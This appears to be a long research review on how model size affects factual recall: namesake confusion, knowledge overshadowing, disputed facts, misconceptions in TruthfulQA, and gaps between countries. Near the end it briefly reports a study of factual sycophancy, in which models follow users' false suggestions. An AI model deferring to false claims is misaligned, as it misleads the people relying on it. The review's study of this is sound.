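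Sedova, Litschko and colleagues ran a similar test on six language models in *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024). They chose 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Jaguar, Amazon and Boeing, and checked that every model could describe both meanings. They then asked for a property that should fit only one meaning, such as a founding year for a company or a date of birth for a person. A reply counted as correct if it was about the right thing, even if the date was wrong.

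The models chose the right meaning 80% of the time when the question didn't include the type, and 90.5% of the time when it did, as in "company Apple". The overall average was about 85%. To find out which meaning each model preferred, the team asked it to group the names by what they had in common. The table gives the results for questions without the type.

| Model | Preferred meaning | Other meaning | Gap in points |
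| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | 87.8% | 63.3% | 24.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 77.6% | 63.3% | 14.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.6% | 75.5% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 87.8% | 85.7% | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8% | 75.5% | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 83.7% | 10.2 |

Sedova and colleagues note that larger models chose the wrong meaning less often. Among the four models with published sizes, the accuracy gap between preferred and other meanings is also much smaller for the larger two. Mistral and Mixtral, a larger mixture-of-experts model from the same developer, come closest to a comparison within a family. They did equally well on preferred meanings, but Mixtral got six more of the 49 other meanings right. This is only weak evidence that size helps, and when the question included the type, Mixtral did slightly worse than Mistral on the other meanings (85.7% against 87.8%).

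When the models made errors, they tended to choose the more popular meaning of a name. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, no model took the question to be about the founder, William Boeing, whose Wikipedia page is less popular than the company's. A few of the questions also don't make clear which meaning is intended. The question about Jaguar's speed is meant to be about the animal, but it could just as well be about the top speed of a car.

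### Does overshadowing get worse with size?

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" for errors in which a frequent association displaces a rarer one. For example, when they asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, because the words "AI scientists" had outweighed "female".

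To measure the effect, the team trained models on made-up sequences of tokens. Pairs of sequences had most of their tokens in common but differed in one detail, and each detail led to its own answer. One version appeared 10 to 100 times as often as the other. After training, the team gave the model the shared tokens with the rare detail and checked whether it produced the common answer. The overshadowing rate is

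$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare detail})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common detail})}.$$

A rate of 1 means the model gives the common answer equally often whichever detail it is given. The sequences contained no names, but the question about Abe Lincoln's instrument has the same structure. The name is the shared part, the instrument is the rare detail, and a reply about the president is the common answer.

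In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the team proposed that the rate follows log-linear trends:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

Here $P$ is how many times more often the common version appears, $S$ is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants. The rate rises with both $P$ and $S$. If the second formula held for names, larger models would confuse namesakes more often, but Sedova and colleagues found the opposite.

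The evidence is much stronger for an effect of frequency than for an effect of size. These are the rates from the 2024 paper, averaged over four frequency ratios.

| Model | Parameters | Common version 10 times as frequent | 100 times as frequent | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
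| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5% | 99.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6% | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3% | 100.0% | 90.6% |

Within the Pythia family, the average barely changes from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then rises by about 4 points at 2.8 billion. Phi-2 is the same size as the largest Pythia model, but its rate is 6.6 points higher. That difference is bigger than the whole range within Pythia, so much of the apparent effect of size could come from comparing different families. The 2025 paper extends the comparison to 13 billion parameters, again by adding other families. Its theoretical derivation covers only frequency and the length of the shared text.

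The rate also counts only mistakes in which the model gives the common answer, so it doesn't measure accuracy. A small model that answers the rare version with nonsense gets a low rate. A larger model could therefore have a higher rate and still answer more of the rare questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues' result about length is more useful in practice. They found more overshadowing when the distinguishing detail made up a smaller part of the text, so adding detail about the intended person should help. This fits the earlier test with company names, where stating the type raised accuracy on the other meaning from 74.5% to 85.1%.

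### Telling namesakes apart from a description

Fairly small models can already separate namesakes internally when the surrounding text makes clear which one is meant. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, gave five models sentences that mentioned, for example, Georgia the country or Georgia the US state, and measured how cleanly each model's internal activity separated the two. All five models, from GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 by the eighth layer, as the model combined the name with the words around it.

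Those scores leave little room for an effect of size. But the team put each sentence in the prompt twice, so the full context came before the second mention of the name. A short question gives a model much less context for identifying which person or thing the name refers to.

Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, show how well a recent model can handle shared names when given a little context. They built GPTKB 2.0, a database of 1.6 million people, places and other things, from facts that GPT-5.1 generated from memory. Of these entries, 131,990 share a name with at least one other, including 309 called "Faculty of Law" and 113 called "Terminal 1".

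When a new fact mentions a person or thing, the system must determine whether the database already has an entry for it. Suppose GPT-5.1 generates the statement that *Munich* is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. A second model, GPT-5-mini, receives this statement with descriptions of up to five similar entries in the database. If the only Munich there is the capital of Bavaria, GPT-5-mini should classify the film as new. The film then gets its own entry with a short description, and the system includes that description whenever it prompts GPT-5.1 for more facts about the film.

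Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the system had merged a new mention with an existing entry of the same name, and 98 of the merges were correct. They also checked 100 pairs of entries with the same name, and the two entries in every pair referred to different things. A version that relied on names alone listed 365 members of the Eurozone, compared with 30 in GPTKB 2.0.

The database helps tell namesakes apart by storing descriptions of them. GPT-5.1 can state facts about many namesakes when the prompt says which one is meant, but the project doesn't test whether it would pick the right one from a question that gives only the name. A manual check found that 94.5% of 200 statements drawn from the whole database were true, but the figure for namesakes could be lower.

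Hu and colleagues also compared three models on matching mentions to entries. In 50 cases where the correct decision was to create a new entry, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini were each right 98% of the time and GPT-5-nano 80%. OpenAI does not disclose their sizes, but the names suggest that GPT-5-nano is the smallest and GPT-5.1 the largest. If so, the smallest model did worse than the middle one, but the task was too easy to show a difference between the middle one and the largest.

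Older models often mixed up people who shared a name, even when given the relevant text. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave five models passages about each name and asked for a biography. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote that the swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer lived until 2022, and the man who died in 1970 was a football coach of the same name.

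Every statement in that biography is true of one Dick Hanley or the other, so a standard fact-by-fact check gave it 100%. Checking all the statements against one man lowered the score to 67%. Across the hand-checked biographies, this correction lowered the scores of Llama 2 and another open model of the same size by 8% to 16%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also tended to merge namesakes, so a fivefold increase in size did not remove the problem. ChatGPT did much better, but its size is not public.

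### Questions that leave open who is meant

People with common names seem harder for models to recall. In Li's test, models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with unique names, after controlling for citations. Models may learn less about each person when many people share a name, or they may describe a different researcher with the same name and be marked wrong.

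The citation counts may exaggerate the gap. OpenAlex, the catalogue Li used, credited a computer scientist named Yan Jiao with 46,000 citations that belong to a namesake in another field. Only 6% of models recognised the computer scientist. Mistakes like this make people with common names look more prominent than they are. The two percentages are averages over many models, so they can't show whether the gap narrows as models get larger.

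How many of Li's questions fail to identify one person or thing? Two audits used different rules and got different answers.

| | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule for researchers | At least two people with the name have 50 or more citations each | Someone else with the name, at another institution, has 100 or more citations |
| Flagged, of 345 | 86 (24.9%) | 59 (17.1%) |
| Rule for Wikidata questions | At least three entries share the name | At least two entries of the same type share the name, and the question doesn't distinguish them |
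| Flagged, of 557 | 45 (8.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |
| Flagged, of all 1,400 | 131 (9.4%) | 89 (6.4%), including one wrong answer |

Benjamin and Lawrence criticise a question about which country Cape Simpson is in. The reference answer is Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. They also criticise a question about the computer scientist Zhendong Su, one of four people with that name who have at least 50 citations.

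Both audits are rough. They may flag too many researchers, because the questions begin with "In computer science", which can rule out a namesake who is a chemist. They also miss other kinds of ambiguity. For example, the nursing school of the University of Texas at Austin opened in Galveston in 1890 and formally joined the Austin campus in 1976, so either year is a defensible founding date.

### How ambiguous questions bend the trend

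Suppose a share $a$ of the questions is ambiguous, and a reply to one of these matches the reference answer with probability $g$ regardless of model size. If a model's accuracy on the clear questions is $A$, its measured accuracy is

$$M = (1-a)A + ag.$$

If a quarter of the questions are ambiguous and $g$ is 0.4, a model that knows every fact scores only 85%, and a true gain of 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in size is measured as 12. The ambiguous questions, rather than any fault in the larger models, make the curve flatter and cause it to level off early.

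Ambiguity can even make larger models look worse. If a test expects Greenland as the location of Cape Simpson, a small model that has learned only about that cape might be marked correct, while a larger one that has also learned about the cape in Alaska might answer "the United States" and be marked wrong. A reply asking which cape the tester means also gets no credit, although it is arguably the best one. The ability to notice ambiguity could also improve with size. When Sedova and colleagues asked models directly whether each name could mean something else, only Llama 3 answered yes for all 49.

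Many questions that had seemed too obscure for all six landmark models were just badly worded. One asked in what year Putnam was founded without saying which Putnam. Li added a detail such as the state or country to questions like this, then tested them on the models again. About 30% of the rewritten questions from the most obscure tier moved down to the fifth, which means that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 could now answer them. Some of the added details may have helped the model recall the fact as well as identify the place.

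The remaining ambiguity had little effect on the overall trend. Removing the 89 flagged questions raised $R^2$ from 0.900 to 0.910, so they had been adding a little noise. Benjamin and Lawrence also changed the scoring when they removed their 131 questions, so their revised size estimates for closed models don't isolate the effect of ambiguity.

### What Li's filter removes

Li's filter removes questions that a weaker model answers correctly and a stronger one gets wrong. Ambiguous questions can produce this pattern, as the Cape Simpson example suggests, so the filter does remove bad questions. But the 15% of candidates it dropped probably include good ones too.

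The filter will drop some questions because a weak model guessed correctly. If none of the six landmark models has learned the answer to a question and each has a one-in-ten chance of guessing it, the filter drops about 40% of such questions, however clear they are. Differences in training text can have the same effect, since the landmarks come from three developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro might miss a fact that appeared more often in the training text of a smaller Qwen model.

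The filter also removes any unambiguous question on which larger models do worse. If overshadowing grew with size, a small model might correctly answer a question about the trombonist while a larger one answered about the president. Li would have discarded that question as ambiguous, so the remaining questions are poor evidence on whether larger models can do worse when people share a name.

This doesn't affect the average trend much. If accuracy on the dropped questions didn't change with size at all, including them would lower the slope from 15.9 points per tenfold increase to roughly 13.5. The slope would be lower still if larger models did worse on them. To find out, someone could reword the dropped questions so that each identifies one person or place, then test models of several sizes from the same family on them.

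## Does size help when sources disagree or repeat a falsehood?

Sources can disagree on the answer to an unambiguous question. The film database IMDb gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, while a website of quotations gives 27 August. Most tests accept only one reference answer, so they can't show whether a model has learned the other. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *ElephantBench*, which tests this with 1,094 closed-book questions for which sources give two accounts.

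### Finding facts that sources disagree about

The team started with web pages that a standard quality filter rejects, because developers are less likely to give the facts on these pages extra exposure when preparing training text. Comparing every pair of pages would have been impractical, so the team compared only pages that shared a topic or mentioned the same name or event. They used Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters to classify each pair as agreeing about a fact, contradicting each other or discussing different things.

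OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then turned 4,127 of the contradictions into 8,254 questions, two for each. One version names the subject and the other describes it, for example as the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity. A language model checked that the original pages supported both answers, and a second one searched the web for independent evidence of each. Three members of the team reviewed the remaining questions. The final 1,094 questions cover only 402 separate disagreements, so many of the questions overlap.

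The facts are also less obscure than the method implies, because a badly written page can state a well-known fact. They include Mother Teresa's birth date and the death toll of the 1918 flu, as well as the European release date of a Nintendo DS game.

A reply counts as complete recall if it gives both accounts, partial recall if it gives one, and failed recall if it gives neither or clearly endorses a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human reviewers 90% to 93% of the time.

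### Larger models usually recall one account before both

Pan and colleagues tested 32 models, including seven sizes of Qwen 3.5. The last column gives complete recall as a share of the questions on which the model recalled at least one account without a clear error.

| Qwen 3.5 parameters | Complete | Partial | Failed | Complete, as a share of complete and partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
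| 2 billion | 1.65% | 17.00% | 81.35% | 9% |
| 4 billion | 9.69% | 39.03% | 51.28% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 12.25% | 46.25% | 41.50% | 21% |
| 27 billion | 19.47% | 55.48% | 25.05% | 26% |
| 35 billion | 21.02% | 55.94% | 23.03% | 27% |
| 122 billion | 28.24% | 57.22% | 14.53% | 33% |
| 397 billion | 32.27% | 59.23% | 8.50% | 35% |

Complete recall rose by about 13 points per tenfold increase in size. Partial recall rose even more over the whole range, but when larger models recalled anything, they were about four times as likely as smaller ones to give both accounts. Most of the growth in partial recall came below 27 billion parameters. From there to 397 billion, partial recall rose only 4 points, while complete recall rose 13.

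This is roughly what S-curves would predict if models learn the more common account first. Partial recall should rise as models learn that account, then fall as they learn the rarer one too. Qwen 3.5's partial recall had not started to fall at 397 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with more than a trillion parameters, may have passed the peak. Its partial recall was 45%, and its complete recall was the highest of the 32 models, at 52.38%. But it comes from a different developer, so size may not be the reason.

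Size made little difference for the two DeepSeek V4 models. Flash, with 284 billion parameters, gave both accounts on 29.98% of the questions, and Pro, with 1.6 trillion, on 31.99%. If they had improved with size at Qwen 3.5's average rate, the gap would have been about 10 points. The same two models were also unusually close on Li's test of single-answer facts, so the small gap may have more to do with these models than with disputed facts.

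Models of equal size can differ much more. Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters scored 10% on complete recall, about half the score of Qwen 3.5 at the same size. Yet the two recalled at least one account about equally often, on 72% and 75% of the questions. The newer model may simply tend to stop after one account.

### Does naming one account mean the other is missing?

The prompt instructs models to state all the values they recall if they remember reputable sources disagreeing, so its wording is not a simple explanation for most of the partial recall. If the prompt had asked only for an answer, a model that knew both dates might reasonably have given just one.

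The test leaves room for judgment about which sources are reputable. Of the 32 models, 18 gave both 26 and 27 August as Mother Teresa's birthday, 13 gave only one date and 1 failed. The complete replies typically explained that she was born on 26 August and baptized on 27 August, which she considered her true birthday. A model that gives only 26 August answers the question correctly but is graded as having partial recall. It may be able to recall the baptism but leave it out as unnecessary.

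Some of the other second accounts are also mistakes. News sites reported either 78 or 80 votes in favour of a New Zealand marriage bill at its first reading, and the tally was later corrected. No model gave both figures. Complete recall in such cases requires remembering an error, so low scores aren't always a weakness.

On average, models gave both accounts on 39% of questions where sources used different measurements or estimates, but on only 18% of questions where sources simply reported different things. For the death toll of the 1918 flu, 30 of the 32 models gave both 50 million and 100 million. Histories of the pandemic often discuss several estimates together, but few people write about a mistaken vote count.

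When Pan and colleagues took the best of the 32 replies to each question, complete recall reached 81%, compared with just above 50% for the best single scores. Giving every question 32 chances overstates what one model could do, but the result shows that at least four fifths of the questions can be answered in full. No model gave both accounts on the other 206.

### How often each account appears

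A model may omit an account because its training text rarely contained it. To test this, the team counted the pages in a public web collection that supported each account, leaving out the pages they had used to write the question. They then fitted

$$R = a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + e.$$

$R$ is the share of models with a given result on a question, such as complete recall, and $e$ is the part of $R$ that the page counts don't explain. $x_1$ is the page count for the more common account and $x_2$ is the count for the rarer one. Both are on a logarithmic scale and measured in standard deviations. Each $b$ estimates the change in $R$ associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in one count when the other stays the same. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

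| One standard deviation more pages for | Complete | Partial | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The commoner account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The rarer account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Models are more likely to recall a fact at all when its more common account appears more often, and more likely to recall both accounts when the rarer one appears more often. If one date appears on a thousand pages and the other on five, another thousand pages with the first date won't help a model learn the second. The 4-point drop suggests that those extra pages may even make the model less likely to mention the second date, as we would expect from overshadowing.

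These are correlations, and the page counts come from a collection that may differ from any model's training text. The regression also averages over all the models, so it doesn't show whether larger ones need fewer mentions of the rarer account. The Qwen 3.5 results are consistent with larger models needing fewer, but nobody has tested this on models with known training text.

### Thinking mode and the second account

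Thinking mode helps a model recall many single-answer facts that it has learned but can't recall directly, and sometimes a second account as well. It raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 points for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

The gains were much smaller for Qwen 3.5, between 0.7 and 4.4 points for models with 9 billion parameters or more. Complete recall fell in the two smallest models, by 0.6 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.4 at 4 billion. Pan and colleagues suggest that thinking can lead small models to suppress the less familiar account, but those losses amount to only seven and four questions.

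In one example, the 2-billion-parameter model without thinking gave 1818 as the birth year of the abolitionist Frederick Douglass and added that some sources suggest 1817. With thinking, it gave only 1818, along with a claim that official records consistently confirmed that year. Because the model could produce the 1817 date, the date's absence from one reply is poor evidence that the model never learned it.

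### When the commoner account is false

*ElephantBench* gives credit for any documented account, whether or not it is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) instead contains questions that many people get wrong because they share a false belief, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror," while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

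The way models learn can make this more likely as they improve. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the texts that answer a question give the false answer, and the rest give the true one. If the model gives the false answer a probability of $p$, its average prediction error is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If 60% of the texts repeat the superstition, a model that has learned the text perfectly gives it a probability of 60%. Lin and colleagues had models always choose the most probable next token, so such a model would state the superstition every time. A smaller model that hasn't learned the saying may produce something vague but harmless.

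They wrote 817 questions of this kind and tested them on four model families. Any reply without a false statement counted as truthful, including "I have no comment". The table gives the results for GPT-3, with the last column found by subtraction.

| GPT-3 parameters | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
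| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |

The share of false replies rose from 63% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. This 17-point drop in truthfulness happened only because vague replies, which counted as truthful, became rarer. The share of replies that were both true and informative rose by 4 points, so the smallest model wasn't a better source of facts.

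Vague replies can't be the whole explanation. Larger models also did worse when the team compared the probabilities they gave to a fixed set of true and false answers, a test that doesn't reward vagueness in the same way. The team had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. But on the 380 questions the team had not filtered this way, that model's average truth score was still lower than the smallest model's (0.28 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1).

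To rule out awkward phrasing as the cause of larger models' lower scores, *TruthfulQA* (2021) changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, which is good evidence that false beliefs caused much of the drop in scores. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) likewise classes the drop as unwanted imitation of the training text.

### Why more parameters may not filter out a shared error

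If the mistakes in the training text differ from one another, a model has some chance of learning the correct answer from what the texts have in common. A misconception is harder to filter out because people repeat it in much the same form.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea by training models on mathematical problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one version the errors were random. In the other, every problem of the same type had an error produced by the same false rule. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability,

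$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

where the sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could produce. A model that simply copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the errors were random, models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution 55% to 57% of the time. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models stayed within one percentage point of 50% at every size. However, the models favored the truth over one false rule that was constructed differently, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why.

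Mathematical exercises are a simplified stand-in for misconceptions. Real training text also contains corrections, such as encyclopedia articles about common myths, and a larger model might learn when to follow them. But the experiment suggests that size alone doesn't make a model more likely to give the true answer than the false one when the falsehood is just as common and consistent.

### Later models reversed the trend

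In a later version of their paper, Lin and colleagues added results for newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Among the largest of these, multiple-choice scores rose with size again, though slowly. A straight-line extrapolation implied that OpenAI's InstructGPT would need $10^{20}$ parameters to reach 48%. Progress has since been faster than that, as the team expected.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had models choose from a list of answers. Accuracy rose with size in all three post-trained families tested. Qwen 2.5 went from 22.4% at 0.5 billion parameters, slightly below chance, to 78.5% at 14 billion. Gemma 3 went from 23.7% at 1 billion to 67.1% at 12 billion. Choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the extrapolation.

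*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after post-training, which helps show how much of the change came from it. The models wrote out their answers, and a language model graded them. The table gives the share of truthful answers in English.

| Family and sizes | Pretraining only, smaller | Pretraining only, larger | Post-trained, smaller | Post-trained, larger |
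| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | 43.3% | 44.2% | 66.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | 40.9% | 48.0% | 71.0% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2, 9 and 27 billion | 46.0% | 55.7% | 82.9% | 84.0% |

The larger model was more truthful in every pair, but by only 1 to 10 points, while post-training added 23 to 37 points. Human grading of 100 answers per model supports the effect of post-training more clearly than the effect of size. The two post-trained Llama 3 models each scored 67%, while the 70-billion-parameter model without post-training scored 36%. With only 100 answers per model, the grading could easily have missed a modest difference between the two sizes.

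Post-training doesn't always improve accuracy. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on *TruthfulQA* fell by an average of 25% after training on human preferences. The effect presumably depends largely on whether the examples and rewards favour true answers. Post-training also seems to affect how much size helps. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), larger post-trained models followed false suggestions less often, while models with only pretraining showed no such trend.

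### Could faults in the test explain the rise?

The multiple-choice version that Shen used always listed the correct answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing, so this fault doesn't explain the results above, but it could have affected other tests that used the same files.

The wording of the answers also hints at which ones are true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on a multiple-choice version of the test without seeing the questions. The test's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. But *Judging by the cover*, an audit from September 2026, found that six stylistic features, such as length and hedging, still identified the true answer 68.9% of the time. For example, 25% of true answers open with a negation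 such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones.

Larger models might be better at exploiting such clues, which would exaggerate the gain from size. After the audit removed the most revealing pairs, leaving 476 of 790, the ranking of 14 open-weight models stayed nearly the same (rank correlation of 0.915). So the clues probably don't explain most of the differences between models, although the size of those differences could still have changed.

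*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the test's creators, raises the possibility that developers also used *TruthfulQA*, or questions like it, to guide post-training. It also reports that scores now seem to improve with size even in models without post-training, so deliberately correcting misconceptions during post-training can't be the only cause. The creators are unsure whether that trend holds when such models write their own answers without solved examples in the prompt.

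## Does a larger model close the gap between countries and cultures?

Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States all publish a total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. When asked in English, language models give figures like this correctly far more often for the UK and the US than for Nigeria. Larger models tend to answer more questions correctly about every country, but their accuracy on the least-known countries doesn't necessarily catch up.

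A fair comparison asks every question in the same language, since a model that has learned a fact about Nigeria may still misinterpret a question about it in Yoruba. It also needs a clear definition of the gap.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a small model correctly answers 40% of the questions about one country and 20% of those about another, and a larger model answers 80% and 60%.

| Measure | Small model | Larger model | Gap |
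| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in points | 20 | 20 | Unchanged |
| Ratio of scores | 2.0 | 1.3 | Shrinks |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.3 | 2.0 | Grows |
| Ratio of odds | 2.7 | 2.7 | Unchanged |

If accuracy on questions about two countries follows S-curves of the same shape, both with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio between their odds (right answers per wrong answer) stays constant as models grow. Reaching a given score on the second country then always takes the same multiple of the parameters needed to reach that score on the first.

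In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models for World Bank statistics, such as population and carbon dioxide emissions, and found error rates 1.5 times higher for Sub-Saharan Africa than for North America. This ratio can rise even while models improve everywhere, so a higher ratio for newer models wouldn't show that they had become worse at African statistics.

The gap only partly matches the division between Western countries and the rest. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often know more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models did worst on African and Asian content at every size tested, but they did well on South American content.

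A small gap can also mean that a model knows little about any of the places. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues asked eight models about everyday customs in five regions of India, such as the usual gift for new parents in South India (bangles). Scores differed by only 3 to 5 points between regions, but the models gave fully correct answers just 13% to 21% of the time. Strict grading explains part of the low scores, because replies that added extra details counted as only partly correct. In a sample of 100 partly correct replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 were marked down for this reason.

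### Applying the customs of 53 countries

*CultureForest* (2026) has 5,378 questions about customs in 53 countries and regions. It tests whether a model can both recall cultural norms and reason from them. In one question, a young man at a family reunion in Kabul wants to greet his female cousin. According to the norms, he should gesture with his right hand, avoid touching her in front of people he doesn't know well, and not wink, so a suitable greeting is to place his right hand on his chest and speak to her.

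Each question comes in three formats. At the easy level, the model picks the best of four options. At the medium level, it judges each option separately and must get all four right. At the hard level, it writes its own answer without options, and a small classifier scores that answer against the norms on a scale from −100 to 100. The table compares two sizes of Qwen 3.5 in thinking mode. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest country scores.

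| Level | Average score, 0.8 billion | Average score, 27 billion | Gap, 0.8 billion | Gap, 27 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 58.6 | 94.6 | 19.3 | 20.5 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 50.8 | 17.3 | 50.6 |
| Hard | 18.1 | 49.4 | 100.9 | 78.2 |

The team concludes that larger models score higher everywhere but that the imbalance between countries does not shrink. The strongest support comes from the medium level, where the gap between countries almost tripled from the smaller of these two models to the larger. At the hard level, however, the gap fell by about a fifth.

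The small model's gap at the medium level is hard to interpret because the model scored 7%, which is close to chance. Tossing a coin for each of the four options would give the right combination one time in 16, or 6%. A model that is mostly guessing can't do much better on one country than on another. As a share of the average score, the standard deviation between countries fell from 52% to 19%.

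Chance also widens the gap as scores approach 50%. With about 100 questions per country, a model that was equally good on all 53 countries would still show a gap of roughly 23 points between its best and worst if its true score were 50%, and roughly 12 points if it were 7%. Averaging the study's three runs lowers these figures somewhat. Chance could therefore explain some of the gap's growth from 17 to 51 points, but not most of it.

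Reasoning may explain more of the gap. The team tested which norms each model knew by asking it whether a norm was true and whether its opposite was false. Knowing the norms behind a question made almost no difference to accuracy in models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, but helped a lot in models with 4 billion or more. Once a model can apply what it knows, its uneven knowledge of different countries starts to affect its scores, so the gap can widen even if that knowledge has not become more uneven.

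### Nigerian statistics in five languages

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this complication by testing plain recall. It uses 100 questions about population and health statistics, each asked about Nigeria, the UK and the US. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote the questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. All the reference answers come from official sources. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

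| Language of the question | UK | US | Nigeria | Nigeria's distance from the UK and US average, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 49.2% | 50.2% | 20.1% | 30 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.9% | 44.2% | 17.5% | 27 |
| Hausa | 35.2% | 35.1% | 15.1% | 20 |
| Igbo | 34.2% | 33.5% | 13.2% | 21 |
| Yoruba | 27.5% | 26.6% | 11.2% | 16 |

Reading down a column shows the effect of language, and reading across a row shows the effect of the country. In English, models score about 30 points lower on Nigerian questions than on questions about the other two countries. They lose 9 points when the Nigerian questions are asked in Yoruba instead of English. Most of the failures on Nigerian questions therefore can't come from poor Yoruba or Igbo.

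The gap was wider for the strongest models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored between 66% and 79% on the UK and US questions in English but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones, a gap of at least 37 points for each model. The average gap across all eight models was 30 points, so the other five must have averaged about 25 points or less. The highest score on the Nigerian questions in any language was 31%, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo.

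Afolabi and colleagues conclude that scale does not help, and their results for models of known size do look flat. On the Nigerian questions in English, the two models with 8 billion parameters scored 11% and 15%, Qwen3 (235 billion) scored 18%, Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) scored 17%, and Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) scored 15%. But these models come from different developers, and with 100 questions each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. The three models that did nearly twice as well are of undisclosed size, so whether size helped them is unknown.

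The source of the answers may better explain the low ceiling. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single survey report published in 2025. Both 8-billion-parameter models are versions of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, so the original model can't have learned the survey's figures in pretraining, and neither could a larger version trained on the same text. The team rejects this explanation because models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but there were only three such questions.

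The UK and US questions may also be easier to guess. Eight of the UK answers and nine of the US ones are about water and sanitation, where a model could often do well by assuming that nearly everyone has access. The same question can therefore be easier for one country than for another.

The team also argues that the Nigerian facts are missing from the models in every language. When they kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English, average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in each language, which rules out trouble with writing the answer. The models may still have encoded the facts, since nobody checked whether they could continue the survey report from its opening, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia pages.

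Models probably store some cultural knowledge that they fail to recall when answering. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested Llama 3 models on mythology. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity scored 0.79 at about 1 billion parameters and 0.88 at 8 billion, while the models' own answers scored 0.09 and 0.25. As in other tests that use classifiers, the difference overstates the possible gain from better recall.

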